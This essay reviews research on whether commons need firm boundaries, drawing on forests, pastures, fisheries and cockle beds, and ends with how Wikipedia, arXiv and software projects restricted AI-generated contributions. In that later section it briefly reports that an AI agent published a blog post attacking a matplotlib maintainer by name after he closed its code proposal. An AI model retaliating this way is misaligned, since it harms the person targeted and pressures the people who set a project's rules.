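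The coders found no clear user or resource boundaries in the communal woodlands of Nyamaropa, Zimbabwe, but they recorded the case as a success. Wood there was plentiful and heavy, so most people collected it near home and had little reason to compete for it. Barnett and colleagues argued that such a case doesn't belong in the comparison because its users had no shortage to manage. This is reasonable, since Ostrom's argument for boundaries assumes a resource that outsiders want.

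Barnett and colleagues also suggested changing some of the codes. In the Yuracaré forests of Bolivia, for example, local rules protected fruit trees and game but not the mahogany that outside buyers wanted, so they proposed coding the rules as unsuited to local conditions. Because they reread only the nine cases that did not fit the theory, their corrections will tend to bring those cases into line with it. A similar rereading of the other 60 might have turned up mistakes in the opposite direction.

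### Fifty villages with written rules

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by collecting the information themselves. Vallury, Shin and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the institutional foundations of adaptive water governance in South India*, studied 50 villages that share reservoirs and canals in Andhra Pradesh and Karnataka. With staff from a local organisation, the Foundation for Ecological Security, they read each village's rules and minutes, interviewed the irrigation committee, and held separate discussions with men and women who were not on it.

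They scored each village on its water supply, the condition of its canals and reservoir, and how far people trusted one another, followed the rules and shared the benefits fairly. Thirty-seven villages did very well, with an average of 7.9 principles. Seven did moderately well, with 6.5, and six did poorly, with 5.7. The gap is much smaller than in the older cases, perhaps because the foundation had helped all 50 villages design their rules and every village had to have written rules to take part, which would have excluded communities that could not agree on any.

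Clear user and resource boundaries appeared in every combination of principles that led to success. But so did six other principles, so the analysis cannot separate the effect of boundaries from theirs. User boundaries were common even in the weaker villages, but the stronger villages were more likely to have a clear resource boundary too. The older cases showed nearly the reverse pattern, with the user boundary being the better sign of success.

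Vallury and colleagues concluded that a village could not govern itself successfully without all eight of these principles, which is a stronger claim than their results support. Even the fullest of their three analyses accounted for only about 45 per cent of the success in the sample, so many successful villages matched none of the listed combinations. Some of those villages could have lacked a principle that appears in every listed combination.

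### What causes what

The association between clear boundaries and success may arise because boundaries protect the resource, as Ostrom argued. But success may also make boundaries easier to establish, because a fishery with good catches can afford patrol boats, and neighbours who already trust one another can more easily agree on who belongs.

In a study that Cox and colleagues discuss, Agrawal and Chhatre examined 95 community-managed forests in India and found that those with guards were in worse condition than those without. Villagers had apparently hired guards after their forests began to decline, so it would be misleading to treat the correlation as a reason to dismiss the guards.

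A third factor may also weaken the boundary and damage the resource at the same time. The Huaorani had a firm sense of which territory was theirs. Then they joined a market economy, grew in number and acquired better equipment, while the government gave oil companies concessions on their land. Their boundaries became vaguer and their forest deteriorated. It is hard to know how much of the damage came from the vaguer boundaries and how much from the new markets and tools.

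The order of events is more informative at Lake Chilika. Catches there held steady from 1970 to 1990, although in the 1980s a government department introduced licences that let outside investors farm prawns in the lake. The fishers protested, and five people died in clashes in 1986. In the 1990s catches fell as low as 21 per cent of their earlier level, according to Barnett and colleagues. The fishers lost control over who could use the lake before the fish declined, as one would expect if excluding outsiders had been protecting the fish. But the prawn farms also altered the lake's ecology, so the harm did not come only from more people catching the same fish.

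To separate these explanations, researchers would need to follow commons before and after their boundaries changed, and compare them with similar commons whose boundaries stayed the same. The satellite comparison of forests on Pemba went some way towards this, and found no measurable benefit to the trees. The experiments with Chilean fishers show cause and effect, but they tested guarding, and only in groups whose boundaries were already clear.

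### A clear boundary is not a count of the people outside it

Both teams that coded the older cases asked whether it was clear who had a right to use the resource. They did not record how many people lacked that right or how hard it was to get, so an open licence like Maine's for lobster could count as a clear user boundary. The success of 31 of 39 cases therefore directly supports knowing who the members are, but only indirectly supports turning other people away.

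In some cases a clear boundary did involve turning people away. The oyster beds of Apalachicola Bay, Florida, were officially open to everyone, but local harvesters kept newcomers out by not telling them where and how to fish, and by banning efficient gear in favour of hand tongs, which take local knowledge to use well. The coders recorded the bay as having a clear user boundary and as a success. Pinkerton and Weinstein, who described the bay, wrote that villagers in another fishery controlled fishing mainly by excluding outsiders, which they called one of the most common methods in community-run inshore fisheries.

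Whittaker, Crippen and colleagues (2021), in *Social-Ecological Institutional Fit in Volunteer-Based Organizations*, recorded exclusion as a separate condition. They interviewed the leaders of 31 voluntary organisations that look after lakes in Vilas County, Wisconsin, and searched for combinations of 17 ecological, social and institutional conditions that led to seven outcomes, such as clear water, plentiful walleye and high participation. Exclusion appeared in none of the successful combinations. Graduated penalties appeared in combinations for five of the seven outcomes.

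This is weak evidence against exclusion, because the researchers chose lakes with public boat ramps, where no organisation could keep visitors off the water. The members also did not depend on the lakes for their living, and more than half of the county's lakefront houses were for seasonal or occasional use. Still, although anyone with a boat could use these lakes, some had no Eurasian watermilfoil, an invasive weed that spreads on boats and trailers.

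## Commons that work without firm boundaries

Unlike the lake volunteers in Wisconsin, cattle herders in the far north of Cameroon live off the resource they share, yet they keep nobody out.

### Open pasture in the Chad Basin

The Logone floodplain is flooded from September to November. When the water recedes, thousands of herders arrive from Cameroon, Nigeria and Niger with more than 200,000 cattle. They find fresh grass there long after the surrounding pastures have dried up. The herders belong to several Arab and FulBe (Fulani) groups. No chief or council allots the pasture, and any of the herders may set up camp, graze and leave without asking permission.

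Mark Moritz, an anthropologist at Ohio State University, has studied these herders for many years. In *Open Access, Open Systems* (2013), he and his co-authors argued that open access had not led to a tragedy there. In *Open property regimes* (2016), Moritz objected to the usual view that open access means there are no rules. The herders have a rule that everyone may graze, and they think it would be wrong to turn another herder away.

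Moritz uses an idea from biology to explain how the herders share the grass. Suppose one pasture grows enough grass for 600 cattle and another enough for 300, and 600 cattle arrive. If half go to each, the cattle on the better pasture have twice as much to eat. Herders on the poorer pasture therefore have reason to move until 400 cattle are on the better one and 200 on the other. Every animal then has the same amount of grass, and nobody gains by moving again. Biologists call this an ideal free distribution. It is "ideal" because everyone knows how good each pasture is, and "free" because anyone can go to any of them. The herders come close to both conditions because they send out scouts, share news and face no restrictions on where they camp. *Simple movement rules result in ideal free distribution of mobile pastoralists* describes a computer model that produced the same pattern from relatively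 simple rules about when to move.

In *Ideal Free Distributions of Mobile Pastoralists in Multiple Seasonal Grazing Areas*, Moritz, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) looked for this distribution in the field. In May of three successive years, at the end of the dry season, they mapped every camp in the floodplain and around nearby Lake Maga. They compared the number of cattle in each camping zone with a satellite measure of green vegetation. A correlation of 1 would mean that the number of cattle rose with vegetation in a perfectly straight line.

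| Correlation between cattle and vegetation | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logone floodplain | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| Lake Maga | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.74 |

Five of the six correlations were statistically significant, and the sixth became significant when the researchers excluded one unusual zone. But they had drawn the zones around the camps, so a zone with many camps may have covered more land and therefore contained more grass, which could explain part of the correlation. Comparing individual squares of land avoids this problem. Squares near camps were greener than empty ones in five of the six cases, though the difference was small in the floodplain.

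The herders did not divide their cattle between the two areas in such close proportion to the vegetation. In 2010 the floodplain had 46 per cent of the cattle and 38 per cent of the vegetation, and in 2011 it had 38 per cent of the cattle and 42 per cent of the vegetation. Cattle are weak by May, so a long walk to slightly better grass may not be worth it. They also need a year or more to learn to thrive on unfamiliar pasture.

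Even a perfect match would show only that herders divide the grass efficiently, not that the grass can support all their cattle. Fishers with free entry would also spread out until no boat could do better elsewhere, and they might still overfish every ground. In the floodplain, the flood seems to prevent overgrazing. Up to two-thirds of the plants' mass is underground, where cattle cannot eat it, and rain and floodwater keep herds away from the rest for about six months a year. The condition of the grass therefore depends more on the flood than on how many cattle came the year before.

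The arrangement has also survived a sudden influx of outsiders. When the armed group Boko Haram drove herders out of north-eastern Nigeria, more than 1,000 households came to the region with about 100,000 cattle. *Pastoralist refugee crisis tests the resilience of open property regime* (Moritz, Garcia and colleagues, 2019) found that the herds in the floodplain still spread out in proportion to the available grass. The crowding frustrated the herders already there, but they remained committed to open access. This is the most impressive evidence for Moritz's case, because the herders kept to the rule even when it put them at a disadvantage.

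Not everyone accepts Moritz's account. Haller and colleagues had blamed open access for overgrazing and damage in the floodplain. In a paper summarised by Ohio State University, Moritz replied that ecological research contradicted them. Not everything in the region is open. In a discussion hosted by IASC Africa, a chapter of the International Association for the Study of the Commons, Moritz said that some watering points were private and some villages had small pastures of their own. Farmers and fishers on the same floodplain also have their own property rules.

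### What open access seems to need

In 2018 Moritz and eleven co-authors compared eight cases in *Emergent sustainability in open property regimes*. They included shellfish gatherers in Ecuador, foragers in Australia and slash-and-burn farmers in Belize, as well as herders and fishers. TABLE, a group that summarises research on food systems, lists the eight conditions that the researchers thought critical:

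- The resource is productive for the number of people using it, so they compete little.
- It varies from place to place and from one time to another, which makes it less useful to control a single area.
- Users can move cheaply to wherever the resource is best.
- They share norms about open access.
- They learn about the resource, both individually and as a society.
- Using the resource may make it more productive.
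- Irregular shocks prevent overuse, such as snowstorms that kill livestock in Mongolia every few years.
- Social, technological or economic limits stop any one user from accumulating too much.

The researchers added five external conditions: few people, room to move beyond the area, a low market price for the product, little outside investment and little state interference. If these conditions change, the researchers expect users to either close the commons or ruin it.

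Under several of these conditions, nobody wants the resource badly enough to take much more of it, so most of these cases fall outside Ostrom's argument. The floodplain is harder for her argument to explain because of the refugees' cattle, but the flood protects the grass there. Like Ostrom, Moritz and his co-authors chose cases that seemed to work, so their comparison cannot show how often open access fails.

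It is also debatable how open some of the eight cases are. In US commercial lobster fishing, Maine's harbour gangs cut intruders' traps, and in Mongolian herding, many winter pastures have recognised users.

### Boundaries that bend

In the Logone floodplain, a herder who finds a pasture full can usually go to another. Robinson (2019), in *Open property and complex mosaics*, argues that open access stops working where something essential is always scarce. In much of East Africa, herds scatter during the rains and converge on a few reliable water sources in the dry season. If only one place can keep the animals alive, herders will compete for it instead of spreading out, which gives them a reason to establish property rights over it.

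The Borana, who herd cattle in southern Ethiopia and northern Kenya, traditionally had stricter rules for some resources than for others:

| Resource | Who could use it |
|---|---|
| Deep wells dug by hand | The clan with rights to the well |
| Enclosed pasture for the milk herd | The local cluster of camps, and very rarely anyone else |
| Pastures for milking and weak animals | Local residents in normal years, and others in a drought |
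| Distant pastures for the rest of the herd | In effect, anyone |

Wells take a lot of labour to dig and maintain, and they are small enough to guard. Distant pastures are large and useful only after rain. The theory of economic defendability would predict roughly this pattern, with access to wells controlled more tightly than access to distant pastures. In a normal year, the elders who managed the land around a cluster of wells decided who could use it, but in a drought that decision could pass to a council responsible for a much larger territory.

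Robinson also discusses Roy Behnke's theory that herding peoples admit newcomers because a larger group can hold more land against its rivals. The Borana took in other communities, such as the Gabra, partly for this reason. If Behnke is right, openness within a territory may depend on keeping rivals out of it. Behnke thinks overgrazing may often occur in such territories, because herders put the need for allies ahead of protecting the grass.

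Scholars had been making similar objections to Ostrom's first principle since the 1990s, and Cox and colleagues collected them in their review. Matthew Turner wrote that among West African farmers and herders, access rules often shift with local politics and land boundaries are fluid. Frances Cleaver thought that the emphasis on clear boundaries had more to do with delivering goods and facilities than with how people organised their lives. Kenneth Ruddle pointed out that a group's rights may fade with distance. Maryam Niamir-Fuller found that neighbouring groups' lands overlapped in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara. The groups managed some areas jointly and negotiated over others as the need arose.

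Several of these critics wanted boundaries more fluid than they took Ostrom's to be, and said they were not defending open access. Ostrom could have accepted much of this, since she knew of herders who used one another's land in turn. Moritz disagrees with her more fundamentally, because he denies that the floodplain needs any boundary around its users.

The critics' objection matters more when governments and aid agencies turn the principle into policy. Robinson reports that attempts to divide rangelands into clearly bounded parcels have often broken up grazing routes and caused conflict. After a 1995 law allocated grassland to individual households in Inner Mongolia, China, grazing became concentrated on the land still used in common, and herders had less room to move during droughts.

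### Winter grass in Mongolia

A Mongolian herder needs to know that there will be grass left near her winter camp when the snow comes, but she also needs somewhere else to go if a drought or storm strikes. A firm boundary would help secure the grass but could leave her stranded in a disaster. Fernández-Giménez (2002), in *Spatial and Social Boundaries and the Paradox of Pastoral Land Tenure*, called this need for both security and flexibility a paradox. She had lived with herding camps in two districts, Jinst and Bayan-Ovoo, for ten months in 1994 and 1995 and surveyed 102 households.

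The herders dealt with the paradox partly by claiming some places more firmly than others. A good winter campsite is sheltered from the wind and has a thick layer of dung from earlier winters, which insulates people and animals. There were not enough campsites for every household, so families inherited them or claimed them through long use. Their claims to the surrounding grass weakened with distance from the campsite. In summer, when grass and water were plentiful, anyone from the district could graze their animals almost anywhere, as could many outsiders.

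Two customs supported this system. Herders were supposed to leave the winter and spring pastures alone in summer, and to let in people fleeing a disaster, who would one day do the same for them. Until the early 1990s, state-run collectives also told herders when to move and penalised those who grazed out of season. Then the collectives broke up, and many townspeople acquired animals and took up herding.

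By 1995 nearly half of the households in Bayan-Ovoo were new to herding. Of those surveyed there, 73 per cent said that others had grazed their winter pasture without permission, compared with 28 per cent in Jinst. Yet 86 per cent of herders in each district tried to keep some grass in reserve. The number of animals had not risen significantly since 1990, so Fernández-Giménez doubted that a general shortage of grass was to blame. Many of the newcomers were poor, had no campsite of their own and could not afford to move often. Herders also no longer trusted one another to move on time. Some stayed near their winter pasture well into summer to guard it, and their own animals ate the grass they were trying to save.

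Most herders opposed formal ownership of pasture because they feared it would limit where they could go. Fernández-Giménez recommended regulating movement instead. Each district would have separate zones for different seasons, and everyone would leave the winter zone by an agreed date. Any herd still there in July would be breaking the rule, whoever owned it, so families would not need exact boundaries between their pastures. She also suggested that residents graze without charge, relatives from neighbouring areas contribute money or work, and strangers contribute more.

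Allington, Fernandez-Gimenez and colleagues later also favoured large zones over formal tenure in *Context matters*. But mobile herders do not always do better on large, widely shared land. In *Community-Based Management*, Hausner, Fauchald and Jernsletten (2012) found that Sámi reindeer herders' winter pastures in Norway were in better condition when they were small and shared by few groups. Groups whose members stayed together throughout the year also did better. Winter pasture is also the land that Mongolian herders try hardest to protect.

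### Access as insurance against drought

Letting neighbours in during a drought works as insurance. Suppose two groups each keep 80 sheep. Each group's pasture can feed 120 sheep in a good year but only 40 in a drought, and each has a drought one year in five, independently of the other.

If the groups keep each other out, each loses 40 sheep in every drought, or an average of 8 a year. If whichever group has rain instead lets in the other's 40 hungry sheep, it has just enough spare grass to feed them, so its own sheep don't go short. The groups then lose sheep only when both pastures are dry, which happens one year in 25, and each group's average loss falls to 1.6 a year.

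The agreement would not help if droughts always struck both pastures together, so herders need friends far enough away to have different weather. *Distinguishing Intergroup and Long-Distance Relationships* predicts that distant ties will be more common where shortages hit whole communities at once.

The hosts also need spare grass. If each group let its flock grow to 120, neither could feed anyone else's sheep. The same would happen if visitors came every year, or if strangers could use the pasture whenever they liked. Reciprocal access therefore differs from open access, as Fernández-Giménez pointed out. Outsiders usually have to offer something in exchange, often a favour or future help. The hosts must know who the visitors are, or they cannot expect the favour back. The visitors Cashdan described asked permission partly for this reason.

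Social ties between communities can also weaken the rules of a commons. Pisor, Borgerhoff Mulder and Smith (2024), in *Long-distance social relationships can both undercut and promote local natural resource management*, drew on research in Tanzania, including the forests of Pemba. A man whose village limits woodcutting may cut wood in his cousin's village instead. People may also harvest more than their own community needs because relatives elsewhere rely on them.

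The same ties can help. If people from two villages keep cutting in each other's forests, the villages may set up a joint committee to limit the cutting. A village that suffers from a neighbour's strict rules may copy them, as some wards on Pemba did. Relationships between several communities can also help them coordinate their rules. Anyone who may need a friend's forest in a bad year has a reason to want it to survive. Pisor and colleagues expect that reason to matter less when people are desperate or cannot see the damage they do.

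### Open to read, harder to change

Reading an encyclopedia article or copying a program does not use it up, so the people who maintain these works have little reason to exclude readers and users. *Open Access and Information Commons* (2020) treats open-source software, shared online content, internet protocols and unlicensed radio spectrum as open-access commons. It attributes their rise partly to the uncertainty of innovation and partly to people's varied motives for contributing.

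A commons that anyone can use may still restrict who changes the shared version, because one person's mistake affects everyone. Anyone may read and copy Wikipedia, and almost anyone may edit most of its articles. But on the English-language site, a new user cannot publish an article directly until her account is four days old and she has made ten edits. Editing articles on some disputed subjects requires an account at least 30 days old and 500 edits. Administrators chosen by the community can block people who cause trouble.

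Open-source projects usually separate use from control more sharply. Their licences let anyone use, copy and alter the code, and strangers can often propose changes to the shared version, but only the maintainers can accept them. In Schlager and Ostrom's terms, everyone has the rights of access and withdrawal, but only the maintainers have the right of management. Unlike a fisher who loses his place in a harbour, someone whose proposal is rejected can copy the whole resource and develop it separately, which programmers call forking.

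These communities do share one resource that users can exhaust, the time of the people who check contributions. Language models made it easy to produce plausible-looking contributions, but people still had to check them. In 2025 and 2026, many communities responded by changing their rules.

In August 2025, editors of the English Wikipedia agreed that administrators could quickly delete articles that a language model had apparently written and nobody had reviewed. The signs included invented references and remarks addressed to a chatbot's user. In March 2026 the editors barred the use of language models to write or rewrite articles, with exceptions for minor copyediting and translation. QEMU, an open-source computer emulator, had decided in June 2025 to decline AI-generated code, mainly because of doubts about who held the copyright.

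Other software projects restricted who could contribute. In January 2026 the company behind the drawing software tldraw began automatically closing code proposals from outsiders. Soon afterwards Ghostty, a terminal program, began requiring new contributors to have someone the project trusted vouch for them. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, instead tried to remove the incentive to send worthless security reports written with AI. After receiving many such reports, they stopped paying people for finding security flaws at the end of January 2026.

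The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers that usually have not yet been peer reviewed, tried several kinds of rule. In October 2025 its computer science section stopped accepting review articles and position papers that had not already passed peer review elsewhere. From January 2026 first-time authors needed a personal endorsement from an established author, because an academic email address was no longer enough. On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. Its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, called this a stopgap. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 that September, and moderators were seeing more thin papers of narrow scope.

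Only some of these changes exclude people, and only the monthly limit is a quota:

| Change | Kind of rule |
|---|---|
| arXiv's limit of two papers a month | A quota, which applies to established authors as well as newcomers |
| arXiv's personal endorsements and Ghostty's vouching | Entry rules, which exclude people until someone already accepted supports them |
| tldraw's closing of outside proposals | Exclusion of all outsiders from proposing code |
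| arXiv's peer-review requirement for some kinds of paper | A condition on the work, whoever submits it |
| Wikipedia's and QEMU's bans on AI-generated material | Limits on method, like a fishery's ban on certain gear |
| curl's end to rewards | Neither exclusion nor a quota, since anyone may still report a flaw |

None of these rules stops anyone from reading the articles or papers, or from using the software.

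A quota for each person does not limit the total if more people can join. If every herdsman may graze two cows, the herd can still grow as more herdsmen arrive. Times Higher Education reported in November 2026 that submissions to arXiv had risen again in October, to a record 42,152. arXiv's limit did not stop the growth, though one month of figures is not enough to tell how many submissions there would have been without it.

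A ban on AI-generated material is harder to enforce than a rule about who may contribute. Maintainers can check whether somebody has vouched for a newcomer, but they can't reliably tell how she wrote her code, so the ban mostly catches people who are careless or who admit to using AI.

A ban on AI-generated text or code works like a gear rule for people, who can comply by writing their contributions themselves, but it excludes AI agents that contribute on their own. In February 2026 a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a library for drawing graphs, closed an AI agent's code proposal because the project had reserved that task for human newcomers. The agent then published a blog post attacking him by name.

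## What exclusion does to those left out

A programmer turned away from an open-source project can copy the code and continue alone, but a woman who is no longer allowed to gather firewood in the nearest forest still has to cook that evening, so she walks farther, burns something else or breaks the rule. Most research on the commons studies members, but a few researchers have asked excluded people what they lost.

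### Firewood in India and Nepal

In 1990 India launched a programme in which villagers protect degraded state forests in return for some of what grows there, and in 1993 Nepal began handing forests over to groups of users. The economist Bina Agarwal visited 87 community forestry sites in the two countries in 1998 and 1999. She reported in *The Hidden Side Of Group Behaviour* (Agarwal, 2001) that many groups had done well by their forests, and that young trees could cover badly degraded land within five to seven years. Under older arrangements, everyone who lived in a village could usually use its commons, but the new groups generally reserved that right for members, so villagers who did not belong to a group could lose access.

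Few of the members were women:

| Groups | Women's place in them |
|---|---|
| Most groups in India's joint programme | Under 10% of members |
| Seven groups in eastern Nepal | 3.5% of recorded users |
| 50 village forest councils in the Indian Himalayas | No women members in 41 of them |
| Committees of 20 groups in West Bengal | 8% of 180 committee members, and none at all in 12 groups |

The entry rules explain part of this exclusion. Of 22 Indian states, eight allowed each household one member, who was always the male head. Another eight admitted a man and a woman from each household, and only three admitted every adult. Granting membership by household, as Japanese villages did, limits the number of claims on a forest but leaves one person to speak for everyone at home.

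Joining a committee did not guarantee a say in its decisions. Many Indian states reserved committee seats for women, but men sometimes chose who would fill them. In Nepal, some women on committees did not know they were members. A companion article by Agarwal, *Participatory exclusions, community forestry, and gender* (2001), distinguishes six levels of participation, beginning with membership in name only.

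Poverty and migration kept other people out. Families who left to find work, or who worked for wages all day, could not easily join patrols or help pay a guard. Where a group shared wood or grass among its members, these families usually got none. Landless families belonged to most of the West Bengal groups but had hardly any committee seats.

When a group closed a forest, women bore most of the burden because they gathered the firewood. Of the groups at the 80 sites with firewood, 45 banned people from collecting it. Twenty-one of these never opened the forest, and 24 opened it for a few days a year. In some protected parts of Gujarat and West Bengal, the time a woman needed to collect one load had risen from one or two hours to four or five, and the distance she walked had risen from half a kilometre to eight or nine. Some mothers took their daughters along to help. The village of Pingot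 in Gujarat won an award for conservation, but women there complained that the men "don't even allow us to look at" the forest.

Women who could not find wood burned dung, crop waste or leaves, fuels that need constant tending. In the Nepalese hills, some went without a winter fire. Landless women had the fewest alternatives because they had few cattle and no trees or crop waste of their own. One group told Agarwal that they went out at night, feeling their way with a stick, because "we are poor, so we have to steal". In one Himalayan village with a forest council, women made up 70 to 80 per cent of reported offenders between 1951 and 1991.

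A short ban could be worth the hardship when a young forest may need time to recover, but women in many regions still reported shortages eight to ten years after protection began. By one estimate, some villages in Gujarat had many times the forest they needed for fuel and other basic needs. Agarwal concluded that the shortages often had less to do with a lack of trees than with women's weak bargaining position under rules set by men who did not have to find the wood. Her evidence comes mostly from unstructured interviews, so it is better for understanding how closure affected these villages than for estimating how common those effects were across South Asia.

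Later household surveys from the hills and mountains of Nepal, conducted in 2003–04 and 2010–11, suggest that the hardship can pass (Libois, Baland and colleagues, 2021, *Community Forest Management*). Households in villages with new forest groups collected less firewood and spent longer collecting it, but these differences disappeared in villages with older groups, probably because the groups had relaxed their rules as the trees recovered. These results are averages across households, so they may not show what happens to the few who still have no right to enter.

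### Ecuador's cockle gatherers

From the 1980s, shrimp farms destroyed many of the places where Ecuadorians dug mangrove cockles, a kind of shellfish, out of the mud among mangrove roots. Since 2000 the government has granted local associations ten-year concessions, called *custodias*, to protect and use the remaining mangroves. By July 2011 these covered 37,818 hectares. Mongabay's *How community custody empowered Ecuador's crab catchers and revived its mangroves* (2025) puts the figure at 98,000 hectares, or 62 per cent of the country's mangroves.

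Isla Costa Rica, an island village of 310 people in El Oro province, received one of the first concessions. Its association mapped the boundary, closed some beds in rotation, and required members to take turns on guard. A member who skipped guard duty could not harvest the closed beds when they reopened. In *Cockles in custody*, the anthropologist Christine Beitl (2011) reported bigger catches and larger shells inside the concession than outside it.

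Isla Costa Rica sent out 15 to 30 gatherers a day, while the mainland port of Hualtaco sent out about 254. Many of the people in Hualtaco came from island families who had left to find schools and jobs. By moving they had lost the right to work in the beds their families had used. Beitl's *Shifting policies, access, and the tragedy of enclosures in Ecuadorian mangrove fisheries* compares El Oro with an area of Esmeraldas province that had no official concessions. Between 44 and 72 people in each province answered the following questions:

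| Share who said they had | El Oro | Esmeraldas |
|---|---|---|
| Lost gathering grounds | 96% | 84% |
| Lost grounds to shrimp farms | 19% | 41% |
| Lost grounds to concessions | 63% | 5% |
| Been in conflict with a shrimp farmer | 55% | 52% |
| Been in conflict with another gatherer | 49% | 12% |

The provinces differ in other ways. In Esmeraldas, for example, the gatherers were traditionally women and children, and the shells sold for less. But conflict with shrimp farmers was about equally common in both provinces, so although the gatherers of El Oro quarreled more with one another, they do not seem to have been more quarrelsome in general.

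In Ecuador, members of cockle gatherers' associations accused independent gatherers of taking undersized shells and ruining the fishery. Beitl and Gaibor, in *Rights-based Approaches in Ecuador's Fishery for Mangrove Cockles*, cite research that found no difference in how members and independents fished. Many independents lacked the time, money or trust in institutions needed to join. An association may therefore be formally open to newcomers and still exclude the poorest of them.

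### How the harvest moves next door

People who lose one gathering ground often move to another. Suppose 100 gatherers work in two equal cockle beds, A and B:

1. Fifty people work in each bed and take 100 cockles a day each, so each bed yields 5,000.
2. An association closes bed A to outsiders. Twenty of the people who worked there are members, and the other 30 have to leave.
3. The 30 still need an income, so they go to bed B. Eighty people now work there and at first take 8,000 cockles a day.
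4. The 20 members limit themselves to 80 cockles each. Bed A yields 1,600 a day and begins to recover.
5. Bed B thins out. Its gatherers find fewer and smaller shells, and some of them move on to a third bed.

The harvest from bed A falls by 68 per cent, but until bed B begins to run out, the total falls by only 4 per cent, from 10,000 cockles to 9,600. The saving comes entirely from the members taking fewer cockles. If they go back to 100 each once their bed has recovered, the saving disappears.

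A researcher who studied only bed A would call the closure a success. Comparing it with bed B would exaggerate that success, because the closure would have caused part of the difference by damaging bed B. Beitl suspected this was happening in El Oro, where shells outside the concessions were fewer and smaller. But she could not compare the same beds before and after the concessions began, and shrimp workers who lost their jobs in 1999 had also taken up cockle gathering.

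Displacement is not inevitable, since a longer trip might persuade people to gather less or find other work. But it can also lead them to gather more. According to *The Effect of Forest Access on the Market for Fuelwood in India* (2018), households farther from a forest spend more time collecting wood and are likely to sell more of it. One reason is that the walk takes as long for a small load as for a large one, so somebody who has walked for hours may as well bring back more.

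The most careful measurement comes from *Can community monitoring save the commons?* (Eisenbarth, Graham and Rigterink, 2021), a randomised trial in 110 Ugandan villages with rights over shared forests. In each of 60 randomly chosen villages, six residents were trained and paid to walk forest paths every month for a year. They recorded cut trees and branches, grazing animals and charcoal burning, and reported to a village meeting. The other 50 villages carried on as before.

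Satellite images showed that about 0.2 per cent of the monitored forest had lost its trees, against 0.4 per cent in the comparison villages, a saving of about 450 square metres per village. But in less closely watched forest nearby, including forest beside neighbouring villages, the loss was about 12,600 square metres greater per village, 28 times the area the monitored villages appeared to have saved.

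That ratio exaggerates the problem. Two of the villages had neighbours with extremely heavy clearing, and the net loss was much smaller without those two villages. Including trees on private land around houses brought the estimated loss close to zero. The safest conclusion is that monitoring moved some of the cutting without reducing the total.

The Ugandan trial tested monitoring rather than exclusion, and all the villages already had clear boundaries. Members probably did some of the extra cutting. Those who went to the meetings thought penalties were more likely than those who stayed away did, but hardly anyone had changed their mind about whether breaking the rules was acceptable. They could avoid penalties by cutting elsewhere, as the simulated villagers avoided a strict limit by harvesting next door. Neighbouring villagers may also have cut more. The damage was worse where the neighbours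 had no organisation to manage their forest.

*Forests to the People* (Baland, Bardhan and colleagues, 2012) found no sign that council management of some forests in the Indian Himalayas harmed neighbouring ones. Ecologists surveyed the forests around 83 randomly selected villages. Each village had five or six patches of forest nearby, usually including one or two that a village council managed. The researchers compared patches around the same village, which removed many differences of climate and community. People had lopped the trees in council forests 20 to 30 per cent less than those in other patches, but canopy cover and regrowth were no better. The researchers measured the forests only once, so they could not follow where people cut before and after a council took over.

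The Ugandan result should not be taken as typical of community monitoring either. Slough, Rubenson and colleagues report that monitoring significantly reduced resource use across projects in six countries, in *Adoption of Community Monitoring Improves Common Pool Resource Management Across Contexts*. The Ugandan researchers also took part in that work.

Whether a commons has succeeded also depends on whose gains and losses count. Barnett, Partelow and colleagues (2020), in *Defining Success in the Commons*, reviewed 45 studies that each compared many cases, and found that most did not specify which social groups had benefited from the success. In Connemara, Ireland, a shellfish cooperative failed to rebuild its native oyster stocks, so both teams that tested Ostrom's principles coded it as a failure. But it did keep fish and shellfish farms from spreading over its members' fishing grounds,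 which the members had quietly wanted. Someone hoping to start such a farm would have judged this result differently.

### Closed membership and hostility

Criticism of exclusion often runs together three kinds of conduct:

- Refusing to share means that outsiders get little or nothing from the resource.
- Shifting costs means that outsiders end up worse off on their own ground, for example because members cut wood there.
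- Attacking means hurting outsiders or damaging their property.

A group can do any of these without the others. When the people of Törbel denied grazing to a stranger who had bought a field, he didn't lose any access he already had. Ugandan villagers who cut wood on neighbouring land shifted the burden onto their neighbours without turning anybody away. The men of Las Huacas, another island community in El Oro, had a reputation for beating trespassers, seizing their catch and stealing their belongings. People told Beitl that the men had done this for years before they received a legal concession.

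Excluding outsiders is more serious when they used to depend on the resource. The gatherers of Hualtaco lost part of their living this way. Exclusion can also unintentionally burden others, as when the people who already worked in the open beds had to make room for those the concessions displaced.

Commons can last without being hostile to outsiders in general. Neighbouring Japanese villages shared land, families in Trentino married outsiders, and the Vedda seldom quarrelled over their borders. These groups all had closed membership, usually with some penalty for trespass. In laboratory experiments, people tend to favour their own group, but this does not necessarily mean they want to harm others.

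Much of the violence in the field studies came after a change in who could use the resource, as at Valença and Lake Chilika. In El Oro the concessions were about ten years old when the gatherers described their quarrels. Maine's lobster gangs are harder to explain this way, because they kept cutting intruders' traps long after everyone knew where the boundaries were.

Outsiders can be violent too. Agarwal heard of patrols in India and Nepal that caught women from other villages, and the women and their families then beat up the patrollers or brought false police charges against them. Women who patrolled informally often tried to persuade other women to obey the rules, but found it difficult to confront aggressive men.

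A boundary can be unfair even if nobody fights over it. A man in Hualtaco told Beitl that he would rather gather only 50 cockles than suffer abuse from the men of Las Huacas. If everyone avoided the place as he did, there would be no fights to record. Very old commons may also lack conflict because the people who lost out from the boundary left or gave up generations ago.

### Whether outsiders would be better off with open access

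Outsiders may gain little from a resource that anyone can use. In the effort model, eleven fishers who share an open ground and act separately each earn 1 more than they could ashore. If three of them close the ground and agree on a limit, their combined gain over working ashore rises from 3 to 36. The eight they turn away lose 1 each, or 8 in total. The three could compensate them in full and still keep 28.

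The argument depends on outsiders having other work, but many cockle gatherers have none, and members are not obliged to compensate them. It also leaves out the fishers at the next ground along the coast, who lose as well if the eight fishers go there instead of finding work ashore.

Evidence from Ecuador gives the defence some support. Shrimp ponds and towns had replaced about 27 per cent of the mangroves along the country's coast. When a shrimp farmer tried to clear more at Isla Costa Rica in 2005, the concession gave the association the legal standing to stop him. *Deforestation, Institutions, and Property Rights* reports that giving rights to local communities significantly reduced mangrove deforestation over the policy's first 12 years. Outsiders benefit too, because young fish shelter among the mangrove roots before they move to other waters.

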